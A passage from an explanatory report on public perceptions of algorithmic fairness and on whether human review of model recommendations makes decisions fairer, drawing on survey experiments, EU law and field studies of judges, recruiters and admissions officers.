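This is weaker support for demographic parity than it looks. The two algorithms in each test were equally accurate, so workers never had to accept extra mistakes in return for equal flagging rates, as a court with a good predictor would have to. Flagging rates are also the easiest measure to see in a picture of ten people. When the researchers calculated all four measures and showed them to workers in a smaller trial, demographic parity still fitted the choices of 17 of 20 people for crime, but only 9 of 20 for cancer. The four criteria also left out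 equal false positive rates, the criterion central to ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS. When the researchers dropped demographic parity and added other criteria, including that one, the software could not confidently match most workers with any criterion.

In a separate survey, workers chose among three medical tools. One was right for 99% of men and 89% of women, another for 92% of men and 90% of women, and the third for 86% of both. The third tool was equally accurate for both sexes, but women would do better with either of the others. People gave more weight to accuracy when the illness was skin cancer than when it was flu.

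In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* (2020), Harrison, Hanson and colleagues asked each of 502 online workers to compare two bail models. One model kept one property, such as accuracy, equal across racial groups and let a second property vary, and the other model did the reverse. People tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but both sides of every trade-off had many strong supporters. No option won a majority close to the 80% that demographic parity had received.

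### Dividing a loan

*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) studied how people judge a human loan officer's treatment of two individuals, rather than a model's treatment of two groups. The officer has $50,000 to lend, and each applicant wants all of it. Participants rated the fairness of three decisions: giving everything to the applicant with the better repayment rate, splitting the money equally, and splitting it in proportion to the repayment rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split is about $31,800 and $18,200.

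In the first experiment, 200 people rated the proportional split as fairer than the equal one, whatever the repayment rates. They also rated it as fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate when the rates were 55% and 50%, or 70% and 40%. When the rates were much further apart, such as 90% and 10%, the ratings of those two decisions did not differ significantly.

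Another 1,800 people also saw the applicants' race. The proportional split remained the favorite, but race affected how people ranked the other two. When the repayment rates were far apart, people considered it fairer to give everything to the better applicant than to split the money equally, but only if the better applicant was Black. Saxena and colleagues see this result as some support for affirmative action. None of the three definitions they tested would predict it, since race is irrelevant under all three once the repayment rates are known.

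The proportional split may have done well partly because it is a compromise between the other two. It also has no equivalent in many real decisions, such as whether to release a defendant, because the outcome can't be divided.

Saxena and colleagues' results are compatible with the earlier ones, because someone could want both a proportional split between two applicants and equal flagging rates for two groups. But the difference in presentation probably matters. Seeing a repayment rate beside each applicant encourages people to reward merit, while seeing ten colored figures encourages them to count how many in each group the algorithm flagged.

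### The facts people think fair to use

People may object to the information a tool uses even if its error rates are equal. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 people about the inputs to a tool that predicts crime. The researchers proposed eight properties that might explain people's judgments, including whether an input is relevant, whether it is reliable, and whether the defendant had any choice about it. For example, a defendant's own convictions and his father's may both help to predict crime, but he had some control only over his own. From a person's answers about the eight properties, the researchers could predict with more than 85% accuracy whether that person would consider an input fair.

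People also care about how an input affects the results. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of 39 studies, describes research on three ways of choosing inputs. Respondents thought it fairest to choose inputs by whether they improve accuracy, next fairest to choose them without regard to their effects, and least fair to choose them by whether they widen the gap between groups. This ranking fits the finding that people value accuracy when the stakes are high, but it is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for demographic parity.

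Some of the variation comes from differences between respondents. Of the 39 studies, 23 took place in the United States and almost all the rest in other Western democracies. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that political views and personal experience of bail decisions influenced which inputs people considered fair. Srivastava and colleagues found no significant differences by politics. In their crime scenario, demographic parity fit 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives. But 74% of their participants were liberal and 19% conservative, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

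### When the groups differ to begin with

People may want equal results because they assume the groups are alike. When base rates differ, a tool that estimates risk correctly and flags every defendant whose risk is above 50% can still produce unequal error rates, even though it applies the same rule to everybody. This effect is known as infra-marginality.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk (all flagged) | 50 | 20 |
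| People with a 20% risk (none flagged) | 50 | 80 |
| Expected number who do not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Of these, flagged | 20 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The tool treats any two people with the same risk the same way, but its false positive rate is three times as high in group A as in group B. How it treats people whose risk is close to 50% shows whether it applies the same threshold to both groups, whereas an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the threshold.

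Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, studied whether people accept disparities that have such a cause. They worried that base rates would confuse participants, so they asked about accuracy instead. In one question, a hospital has two cancer models, one trained only on patients of Race A and right 88% of the time, the other trained only on patients of Race B and right 78% of the time. There is three times as much data for Race A. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one with 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

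When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred a final system that was also equally accurate. When the models' accuracy differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. Its lead over the system with the average accuracy for both races was statistically significant, but its lead over the best system was less certain.

Oddly, the best system did not win easily, even though it would help patients of Race B without making patients of Race A worse off. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants judged the final systems by how far each departed from the separate models. Some participants may also have doubted that a system could be that good for both races.

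Participants' ratings also depended on how much data each group had. When the group with lower accuracy had less data, participants rated no system as significantly fairer than the others, but when that group had more data, they usually rated the unequal system as significantly fairer. They seem to have been less willing to accept an accuracy gap that a hospital might close by collecting more records.

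The participants were 85 mostly young people with some technical training, out of 380 who started the survey in the winter of 2023–24. They accepted unequal accuracy when they saw a reason for it, which is some evidence that they would accept unequal error rates for the same reason. But accuracy combines both kinds of mistake, so a hospital system could be equally accurate for two races while missing more cancers in one and raising more false alarms in the other. We also can't infer from the experiment how an innocent member of group A would feel about a 33% chance of being wrongly flagged.

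### Less outrage at an algorithm

The best-known comparison of reactions to people and machines concerns sex discrimination in hiring. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies. In most of them, participants read about a technology company that hires almost no women because, in the first stage of screening, either a human resources specialist or an algorithm systematically rates women lower than men. These are some average answers from three of the studies, on scales from 0 to 100.

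| | Specialist | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice was the motive | 75 | 59 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 73 | 61 |
| Negative view of the company | 60 | 54 |
| Positive view of the company when the screening favored women | 51 | 42 |
| Company is liable for intentional discrimination | 67 | 49 |

The gap in outrage was not statistically significant among the first 240 people, so the researchers registered a plan for a larger sample, and that sample confirmed the gap. They also found it in five more experiments, including ones on race and age discrimination and one with about 1,500 people in Britain. The size of the gap varied a good deal.

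The explanation appears to be motive. Once the researchers controlled for how prejudiced each decider seemed, whether the decider was a person or an algorithm no longer made a significant difference. To test this more directly, they varied who had written the algorithm. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was 5.85 for a human discriminator and 5.83 for an algorithm from a company known for treating women badly. It was 5.52 when participants knew nothing about the programmers, and 4.96 when the algorithm came from a company founded by women that paid men and women equally.

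Among 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap, so ignorance of technology doesn't seem to explain it.

Using an algorithm did not always benefit the company. In one study, before participants heard of any discrimination, they were angrier at the company for using software to screen applicants than at the company that used a human specialist (24 compared with 11 on the 100-point scale). News of discrimination increased their anger less when the company used software, but they ended up about equally angry at both companies (65 and 60, not a significant difference).

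The result on liability also calls for caution, because all the participants were men and they read that the lawsuit required proof of discriminatory intent. Participants who called the company less liable may just have been applying that rule. The study doesn't show that people would excuse the company under a disparate impact test, which doesn't require proof of intent.

### Machines that decide who dies

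The evidence is less consistent for life-and-death choices. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless somebody diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) summarizes earlier research in which Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people considered it more permissible for a robot than for a person to sacrifice one to save four. People blamed a human much more for acting than for doing nothing, but they blamed a robot almost as much for doing nothing as for acting. They seemed to expect a robot to decide by the number of lives saved. But Takanori Komatsu and colleagues found that judgments of wrongness didn't depend on whether a human or a robot made the decision.

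In Zhang and colleagues' own trolley experiment, 195 students blamed an AI program more than a railway worker (ratings of 44 and 32 out of 100), whether or not it diverted the trolley. But they did not judge the AI's choice significantly less permissible or more wrong, and the result on wrongness agrees with Komatsu's. Another 194 students read a version in which saving five people requires pushing someone off a footbridge. They judged pushing more harshly than doing nothing, but did not judge the AI and the human significantly differently.

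Whether people are more lenient toward machines therefore depends on the situation. The students blamed a machine more than a human in the trolley dilemma, while participants in the hiring studies were less outraged at a machine. This may be because readers of the hiring story can suspect a human specialist of disliking women, whereas the railway worker has no obvious bad motive, so people have no reason to judge the machine less harshly for lacking one.

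### When the decision goes against you

The participants in the hiring studies read about harm to other people, but Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, asked 2,794 people in six experiments to judge decisions that affected them. In one experiment, participants imagined that either a human resources manager or an AI system resolved their dispute with a coworker over a bonus. When they won, they rated the manager and the AI system about equally fair. When they lost, they rated the AI system about half a point fairer on a seven-point scale. Those who considered the decider fairer also found the decision more acceptable.

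In another experiment, students faced a small but real consequence. After practicing clicking on dots, they all had to do five more rounds, supposedly because an AI or a research assistant had found their performance unsatisfactory. They rated the AI as fairer, apparently because it seemed less emotional.

Two of the three questions in the fairness scale asked whether the decider was impartial and free of bias, so the results may reflect a belief that AI is neutral more than a belief that its decisions are deserved. Choi and Chao also tested a warning that AI can learn the biases of human managers. People who lost the bonus dispute gave the manager the lowest fairness rating. They rated AI about 0.16 points higher than the manager with the warning and about 0.29 points higher without it. Choi and Chao conclude that the warning reduces AI's advantage. That is plausible, but the rating for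 AI with the warning was not clearly different from either of the other two.

Other researchers have found the opposite preference. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?* describes the evidence as mixed and cites a study in which students lost confidence in their essay grades after learning that an AI had assigned the grades. Choi and Chao suggest that the situation may matter. Their participants stood to lose something in an organization they already belonged to, whereas some earlier studies asked about people applying for something new.

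Most real systems combine a model with a person. In *Humans versus machines*, Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) varied who made the final decision in a large vignette experiment, in which people rate short invented cases. When an algorithm made a recommendation and a person then decided, respondents thought this was about as fair as a decision made mainly by a person, and fairer than one made by the algorithm alone. In a study of 223 people, Yurrita and coauthors found that a human decision-maker's profile affected perceived fairness by changing how capable and honest that person seemed. A reviewer with an impressive profile might be rated just as fair even if they approved everything the algorithm recommended.

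### Can a survey show what is fair?

These studies all measure what people think is fair. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that researchers who match formal criteria to public opinion assume that people are good judges of fairness. Srivastava and colleagues call their approach descriptive, but they also argue that the most appropriate criterion is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness, which is a moral claim that a majority in a survey cannot prove.

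Public opinion can still be relevant. A court may have good reason to avoid a rule that defendants consider illegitimate, and a legislature choosing between incompatible criteria should probably know what voters want. Experiments can also reveal judgments that need a justification. Choi and Chao's participants rated the loss of the same bonus as fairer when an AI system made the decision than when a manager did. They were right only if the system was more impartial than the manager, and checking that would take an audit of the particular system rather than a questionnaire.

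If these experiments are a good guide, employees who get no bonus will feel more fairly treated when their company says an AI made the decision, even if the company is lying and its managers still decide.

The reduced outrage at algorithms raises a similar problem. Bigman and colleagues don't consider it irrational or a bias, and there is a good case for agreeing. Most of us resent a deliberate kick more than an accidental one that hurts just as much. An algorithm doesn't despise women, so people who are angered by contempt have less reason to be angry. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) conjectures that people get angry at biased AI because they treat it as a substitute moral agent. If so, the outrage people still feel may be the mistake. Participants rated the resume-screening algorithm's prejudice at 59 out of 100, which seems high for software.

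Other answers are harder to defend. In the first hiring study, people agreed less strongly that the algorithm had discriminated and had treated men and women differently (80 out of 100, compared with 89 for the human). But in both versions of the story, women systematically received lower ratings, and that is true whatever the decider's motive.

Outrage also leads people to complain, boycott companies and demand changes, but how much a change is needed depends mostly on the harm. If a prejudiced manager wrongly rejects 50 women and an algorithm wrongly rejects 5,000, the algorithm is more urgent to fix. The company may also deserve blame for negligence if it bought the algorithm without testing it or ignored complaints, even if nobody there dislikes women. It therefore seems reasonable to be less angry at an algorithm than at a bigot, but not to demand less of the company. Participants were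 more lenient toward programmers from an egalitarian company, but a regulator should not be, because the company's values don't make the rejected women any better off.

These reactions may change as people get used to newer systems. Bigman and colleagues' participants answered before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and they read short descriptions of software that rated applicants or, in some studies, decided whom to hire. People might attribute more of a mind to a chatbot that explains each rejection fluently. In one of the eight studies, the researchers described the algorithm as humanlike, with its own tastes and opinions. This raised its perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100, but outrage stayed at 52. A humanlike chatbot might therefore seem more prejudiced without making people angrier, though talking with one could have a stronger effect than reading a description.

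## Does a human in the loop make decisions fairer?

With a human in the loop, a person reviews a model's recommendation before it takes effect and can accept or override it. Kern and colleagues found that survey respondents rate an algorithm's recommendation as fairer when a person makes the final decision, and European law relies on a similar idea. Whether this makes decisions fairer depends on the comparison, because a reviewer may decide more fairly than the model would alone but less fairly than she did before she had the model.

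### What European law asks of the reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A bank can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorizes it or the customer explicitly consents. When the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the customer ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

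The word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid the rule by paying somebody to approve whatever a model recommends, then saying that a person decided. A related argument came up in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a German case referred to the CJEU. A lender had turned down a woman after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA gave the woman her score but, citing trade secrecy, would not say how it had weighted the facts. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that this argument could leave her without any explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the lender didn't have the information.

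The EU's Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument. According to the National Law Review, it held that calculating a score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. On this reasoning, adding a human reviewer doesn't help a company much if the reviewer nearly always follows the score.

Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed amending it in a package of reforms called the Digital Omnibus. But *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights organization EDRi, reports that a compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appears to have dropped the amendment, which EDRi welcomed. The GDPR reforms were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

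*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, lending and policing as high-risk. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a model's advice when they should question it. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

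Under the original wording of the European Commission's *Article 26*, companies that use a high-risk system must themselves assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority," and support them.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. For systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the rules start on August 2, 2028. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same two dates for the oversight duty.

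The delay also gives regulators time to work out how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when a reviewer is sufficiently aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough. A recruiter with 300 applications to clear by Friday may know about automation bias and still accept the computer's list. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that by concentrating on developers, the Act neglects the design of a system and the setting in which people use it, both of which can cause the bias.

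### Correcting mistakes or taking responsibility

In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) identify three hopes for human review in the literature: that the reviewer will correct errors and bias, that somebody will be answerable for the decision, and that a person will show empathy. Their example of empathy is a teacher who gives a failing student more time after learning that the student has been looking after siblings.

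A reviewer can meet one of these hopes without the others. Suppose a bank gives an employee two minutes to review each automated loan refusal. She will probably miss most of the mistakes, but her name is on every refusal. If the refusals turn out to be discriminatory, the bank can say that a trained member of staff approved them. TechDispatch's *Human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor, uses Madeleine Elish's term for someone in this position, a "moral crumple zone." The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The employee absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the technology.

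The two aims also need different evidence. Researchers have to compare decisions made with and without reviewers to find out whether reviewers correct errors. To judge whether it is reasonable to hold a reviewer responsible, they have to ask whether she had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly serves the aims of fairness, one reason being that it lacks provisions on oversight by the organization as a whole.

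Most experiments address the first aim, and the largest one on discrimination came from the European Commission itself.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between applicants. The applicants came from a group of 528 members of the public whom the researchers had recruited in February 2023. These recruits added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, then played a game of trust. Each received a loan of 100 units, which an investment turned into 300, and decided how much to give back. On average, they got 61 sums right and returned 108 units.

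Gaudeul and colleagues used these results to train models that predicted who would be among the top 30%. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. "Fair" here means only that a model didn't use those two traits. The researchers had first tried software that corrects for bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time. Leaving out the two traits lowered accuracy from about 92% to 85% in banking and from 91% to 85% in hiring. These accuracy figures may be too high, since the researchers had no separate data for a final test.

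Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. One of the choices determined their pay, so they had a reason to pick people who would do well. About a third decided alone, a third saw recommendations from a fair model, and a third saw recommendations from a generic model. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

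| Adviser | Participants | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Favored women | Favored Germans |
| "Fair" model | 474 | No gap | Favored Germans |
| "Generic" model | 477 | Favored men | Favored Germans |

The fair model removed the gender gap, and the generic model reversed it, putting women at a disadvantage. Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one.

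Participants' own preferences also affected their choices. Before choosing, they had said what kind of applicant they favored, and Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians. Participants acted on these preferences about equally in all three groups. This is mildly reassuring, because Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that a biased person might use an unbiased score as a baseline and discriminate more precisely. But it also means that the fair model didn't make people care less about nationality.

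In interviews afterward, 13 of the participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override a model and a way to learn whether their decisions had been right. They also thought they were better than software at judging an applicant's softer qualities, and doubted that an AI could grade an interview. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

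The experiment supports this if we compare people who had the generic model with people who had no model. Compared with using the generic model alone, having participants review its advice probably helped women, since the model strongly favored men and participants ignored much of what it recommended.

### How people can follow a model too much and too little

Article 14 mentions automation bias but not its opposite, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a model's advice even when following it would give better results. As a group, the professionals in this experiment had both problems.

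Participants rejected a lot of good advice. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either kind of model, but people with a model earned no more than people without one.

Even a little influence from a model can reverse a small bias in people's decisions. Suppose people see 100 pairs, each with a man and a woman, and without advice they choose the woman in 52. A biased model recommends the woman in only 20. If people copy the model in one pair out of ten and otherwise decide as before, they will choose the woman about 49 times (0.9 × 52 + 0.1 × 20), so the outcome changes from slightly favoring women to slightly favoring men.

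Whether a participant was right to follow the generic model depends on the aim. Its predictions were accurate, so rejecting them cost money and looks like algorithm aversion. But following it when it favored men, after a warning about discrimination, looks like automation bias. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found aversion rather than automation bias, although their results better fit their introduction, where they say that both matter.

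Training reviewers to be more suspicious of models will reduce automation bias, but it may also lead them to reject a fair model more often and go back to their own preferences.

### Judges and a pretrial risk score

The professionals in the Commission's experiment chose between strangers for a few euros, while judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, took part in a trial with real defendants. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to impose cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,891 of these decisions in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* For a random half of the cases, the judge saw the results of the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risks of missing court, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend a signature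 bond or cash bail.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

Judges agreed with the tool in about three out of four cases when they saw its recommendation, but they would have agreed with it in 70% of cases without seeing it. An official who looked only at the cases with a recommendation could therefore overestimate the tool's influence, which was about 5.6 percentage points. The tool led judges to impose cash bail in some cases and not to in others, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed.

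To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with selective labels, because nobody knows what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Randomization solves this problem. Suppose each half of the trial contains 1,000 defendants, of whom an unknown number, H, would behave well if released. Judges release 750 in each half.

| | Without the score | With the score |
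|---|---|---|
| Released, and behave badly | 150 | 140 |
| Released, and behave well | 600 | 610 |
| Given bail, but would have behaved well | H − 600 | H − 610 |
| Total mistakes | H − 450 | H − 470 |

Because the defendants were randomly split into the two halves, H should be about the same in both. The judges therefore made 20 fewer mistakes with the score, whatever H is. This method can measure how much the score changed the number of mistakes, but not the total number.

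In the real trial, giving judges the tool made no significant difference. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have done worse than the judges, significantly so for missed court dates and violent crime. A large language model would also have made worse decisions than the judges, though any model the researchers could have used in 2024 is now old.

In Dane County, judges who saw the score did better than the score alone and about as well as judges who didn't see it. This is a good reason to keep the judge, but it gives little support for using the score. Even with the same overall error rate, judges who see the score could make more of their mistakes about one group than before.

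### Admissions officers who ignore the number

The Dane County trial varied whether judges saw a recommendation, while in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) varied which score people saw. They worked with a selective American university that had stopped requiring standardized tests. The university helped its admissions officers decide which applications to read first by giving them a score from 1 to 10 that estimated each applicant's chance of admission.

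The researchers built two models that differed only in whether they were trained on one or two years of past applications. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. A student might get a 7 from one model and a 5 from the other for reasons unrelated to her. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers would see. If the officers relied heavily on the score, some students would get in because of a developer's arbitrary choice of training data.

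There was little sign that the displayed score affected who was admitted. When the two models disagreed about applicants, those shown with the higher score were 0.42 percentage points more likely to get in, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect was also small for applicants from underrepresented minorities and for those whose parents had not gone to college, and it didn't grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened.

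The result is less conclusive than it sounds. The margin of error allows for an effect of up to 1.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an effect that size would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter.

If the officers did ignore differences between the scores, they protected students from an arbitrary part of the model. But they would presumably have ignored a better model too. Reviewers' independence helps them guard against a bad model, but it also makes their own mistakes harder to correct with a good one. Lee and colleagues note that their measure doesn't show whether the officers' decisions were right.

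### Recruiters who could skip the list

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) found a case in which people and a model together seemed to do better than either alone. They studied 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system listed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the list before running their own searches, or skip it. They contacted an average of 23 people per vacancy.

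Kaya and Bogers calculated the share of available women and the share of available men whom recruiters contacted, then divided the women's share by the men's. A ratio of 1 would mean that women and men had the same chance of being contacted, which is demographic parity.

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top choices, if recruiters had contacted them all | 0.699 |
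| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.854 |
| Of these, chosen from the list | 0.791 |
| Of these, found in later searches | 0.876 |

The candidates recruiters chose from the AI's list were more balanced than the AI's own choices, but less balanced than those recruiters found for themselves. Surprisingly, the last row shows that recruiters who had looked at the list found a more balanced group in their own searches than colleagues who hadn't. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the recommendations influenced how recruiters searched. The numbers also rose at each step, from the CVs recruiters saw to those they opened to the people they contacted, so closer attention may have helped.

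However, recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the job was to fill, so this was not a randomized comparison. They may have used the list more for jobs with a larger pool of suitable women. The AI's top choices were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used the list (0.710) than for all vacancies (0.699), which is weak evidence of this. That difference is much smaller than the improvement recruiters made to the AI's choices, but it is about a quarter of the 0.041 gap between recruiters who used the list and those who skipped it.

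It is also unclear how recruiters could have deliberately balanced the sexes, because the search results hid names, photos and gender. A better overall ratio can also hide problems in particular occupations. In childcare, for example, women made up 63.7% of the CVs, but recruiters still contacted men at a higher rate.

### Overrides that narrow a gap and overrides that widen it

Reviewers can change a model's effect most by overriding it, and they often do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges frequently reject the recommendations. Lee and colleagues note in their review of field studies that an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial, by Imai and colleagues in 2023, also found little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterward. There is little evidence on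 when overriding a model improves decisions.

Some of the best evidence for overrides comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible abuse or neglect see a risk score and decide which reports to investigate. Lee and colleagues cite research by Cheng and colleagues, which found that the gap between investigation rates for reports about Black and white children was 9% with the staff's decisions and would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who studied the same hotline, found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

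The second finding makes the first more persuasive, because a smaller gap is not an improvement if staff achieve it by overlooking children in danger. These workers seem to have had some ability to tell good scores from bad ones. They had heard the caller's story, much of which the score may not have reflected.

Kentucky is the usual counterexample. The state introduced default bail recommendations based on risk scores, which judges could override. Albright found that judges overrode them to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, so their discretion increased the racial gap in detention. This is compatible with Narayanan's account, in which the gap arose between counties rather than within them. If judges in racially mixed counties override lenient recommendations more often, Black defendants will face harsh overrides more often across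 the state.

Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia responded to risk scores when sentencing people for felonies, giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But the judges were lenient toward young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The state didn't get the improvement in public safety that the tool's designers had expected.

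A judge can agree with the tool's prediction and still consider a young defendant less to blame, so the leniency is not necessarily a failure of oversight. The legislature could reasonably object that the leniency defeats the purpose of the tool, but that would be a disagreement about what sentences are for.

A model can also change a reviewer's priorities even when the reviewer never overrides it. According to Lee and colleagues, laboratory experiments by Green and Chen suggest that risk assessments affect how much weight people give to risk relative to other considerations. Suppose a judge used to ask both whether a defendant would come back to court and whether he would lose his job if jailed. If she now has a precise number for the first question but none for the second, she may start to decide on the first alone. Her predictions could become more accurate while she jails people she would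 previously have been right to release.

### What makes an override helpful

The simplest test of a reviewer's overrides is how often the recommendations she rejects are wrong. Suppose a tool is right in 70 of 100 cases, and a reviewer overrides 30 of its recommendations.

| | Rejected recommendations that were wrong | Right decisions afterward |
|---|---|---|
| She overrides at random | 9 of 30 | 58 of 100 |
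| She can often spot errors | 18 of 30 | 76 of 100 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a reviewer's overrides help only when more than half of the recommendations she rejects were wrong, because each right recommendation she rejects cancels the gain from rejecting a wrong one. This gets harder as tools improve. If the tool were right in 90 of 100 cases, a reviewer who overrode 30 recommendations would end up with at most 80 right decisions, even if she caught all ten errors. A rate of overriding that was sensible with an old risk score may therefore be harmful with a better model.

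To pass this test, a reviewer needs relevant information that the model lacks. The hotline workers had information from the call itself. A judge may learn in court that a defendant missed his last hearing because he was in the hospital. An override is less likely to help when the judge reacts to something the model already uses, such as a serious charge, or to something irrelevant, such as the defendant's manner.

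The human reviewer also has to pay attention, which a good model can make difficult. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when they had a better one, as if they had fallen "asleep at the wheel." Lee and colleagues cite a study by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations, the ones oversight is supposed to catch.

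Accurate overrides can still be unfair. Suppose a tool wrongly flags ten white and ten Black defendants as dangerous, and a judge catches ten of these errors, releasing nine white defendants and one Black defendant. Ten fewer people are wrongly jailed, but nine of the ten still in jail are Black, whereas the tool alone would have wrongly jailed equal numbers from each group. Reviewing her overrides one at a time would not reveal this disparity, because each was correct. A court would have to compare how often she overrides the tool for each group.

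Recording overrides and the reasons for them makes that comparison possible. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring overrides for bias and reserving them for matters that only a person can judge. Records have limits, though. Brayne and Christin observed a police department and a criminal court and found that algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the organization. An officer who disagrees with a score might change the information he enters to get a different one, and the records would then show that he followed the tool.

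The Dane County trial suggests how an employer or a court that already uses a model could test the model's effect on reviewers' decisions. The employer or court could withhold the recommendation in a random share of cases and, if there are enough cases, compare the results for each group with and without it. A certificate of training or a high rate of agreement can't show this effect.

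## How should decisions be divided between people and models?

An organization can test whether a model's recommendations help reviewers on average by withholding them at random. But a reviewer who is no more accurate than the model overall may still be much better at one kind of case and much worse at another. If the organization knew which kinds of cases each handled better, it could assign each case to whichever was more likely to get it right. This would help most when the person and the model use different criteria, because they then tend to make different mistakes.

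### Passing a case to the better decider

Learning to defer means training a model to decide some cases itself and pass the rest to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed it to improve on systems that give a person every case the model is unsure about. Those systems don't account for how accurate the person is. For example, if a model is poor at recognizing a rare form of melanoma that has no pigment, but the doctor is even worse, the model should still make the diagnosis.

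In the training formula, s is 1 if the model passes a case on and 0 if it decides the case:

total loss = sum over all cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss]

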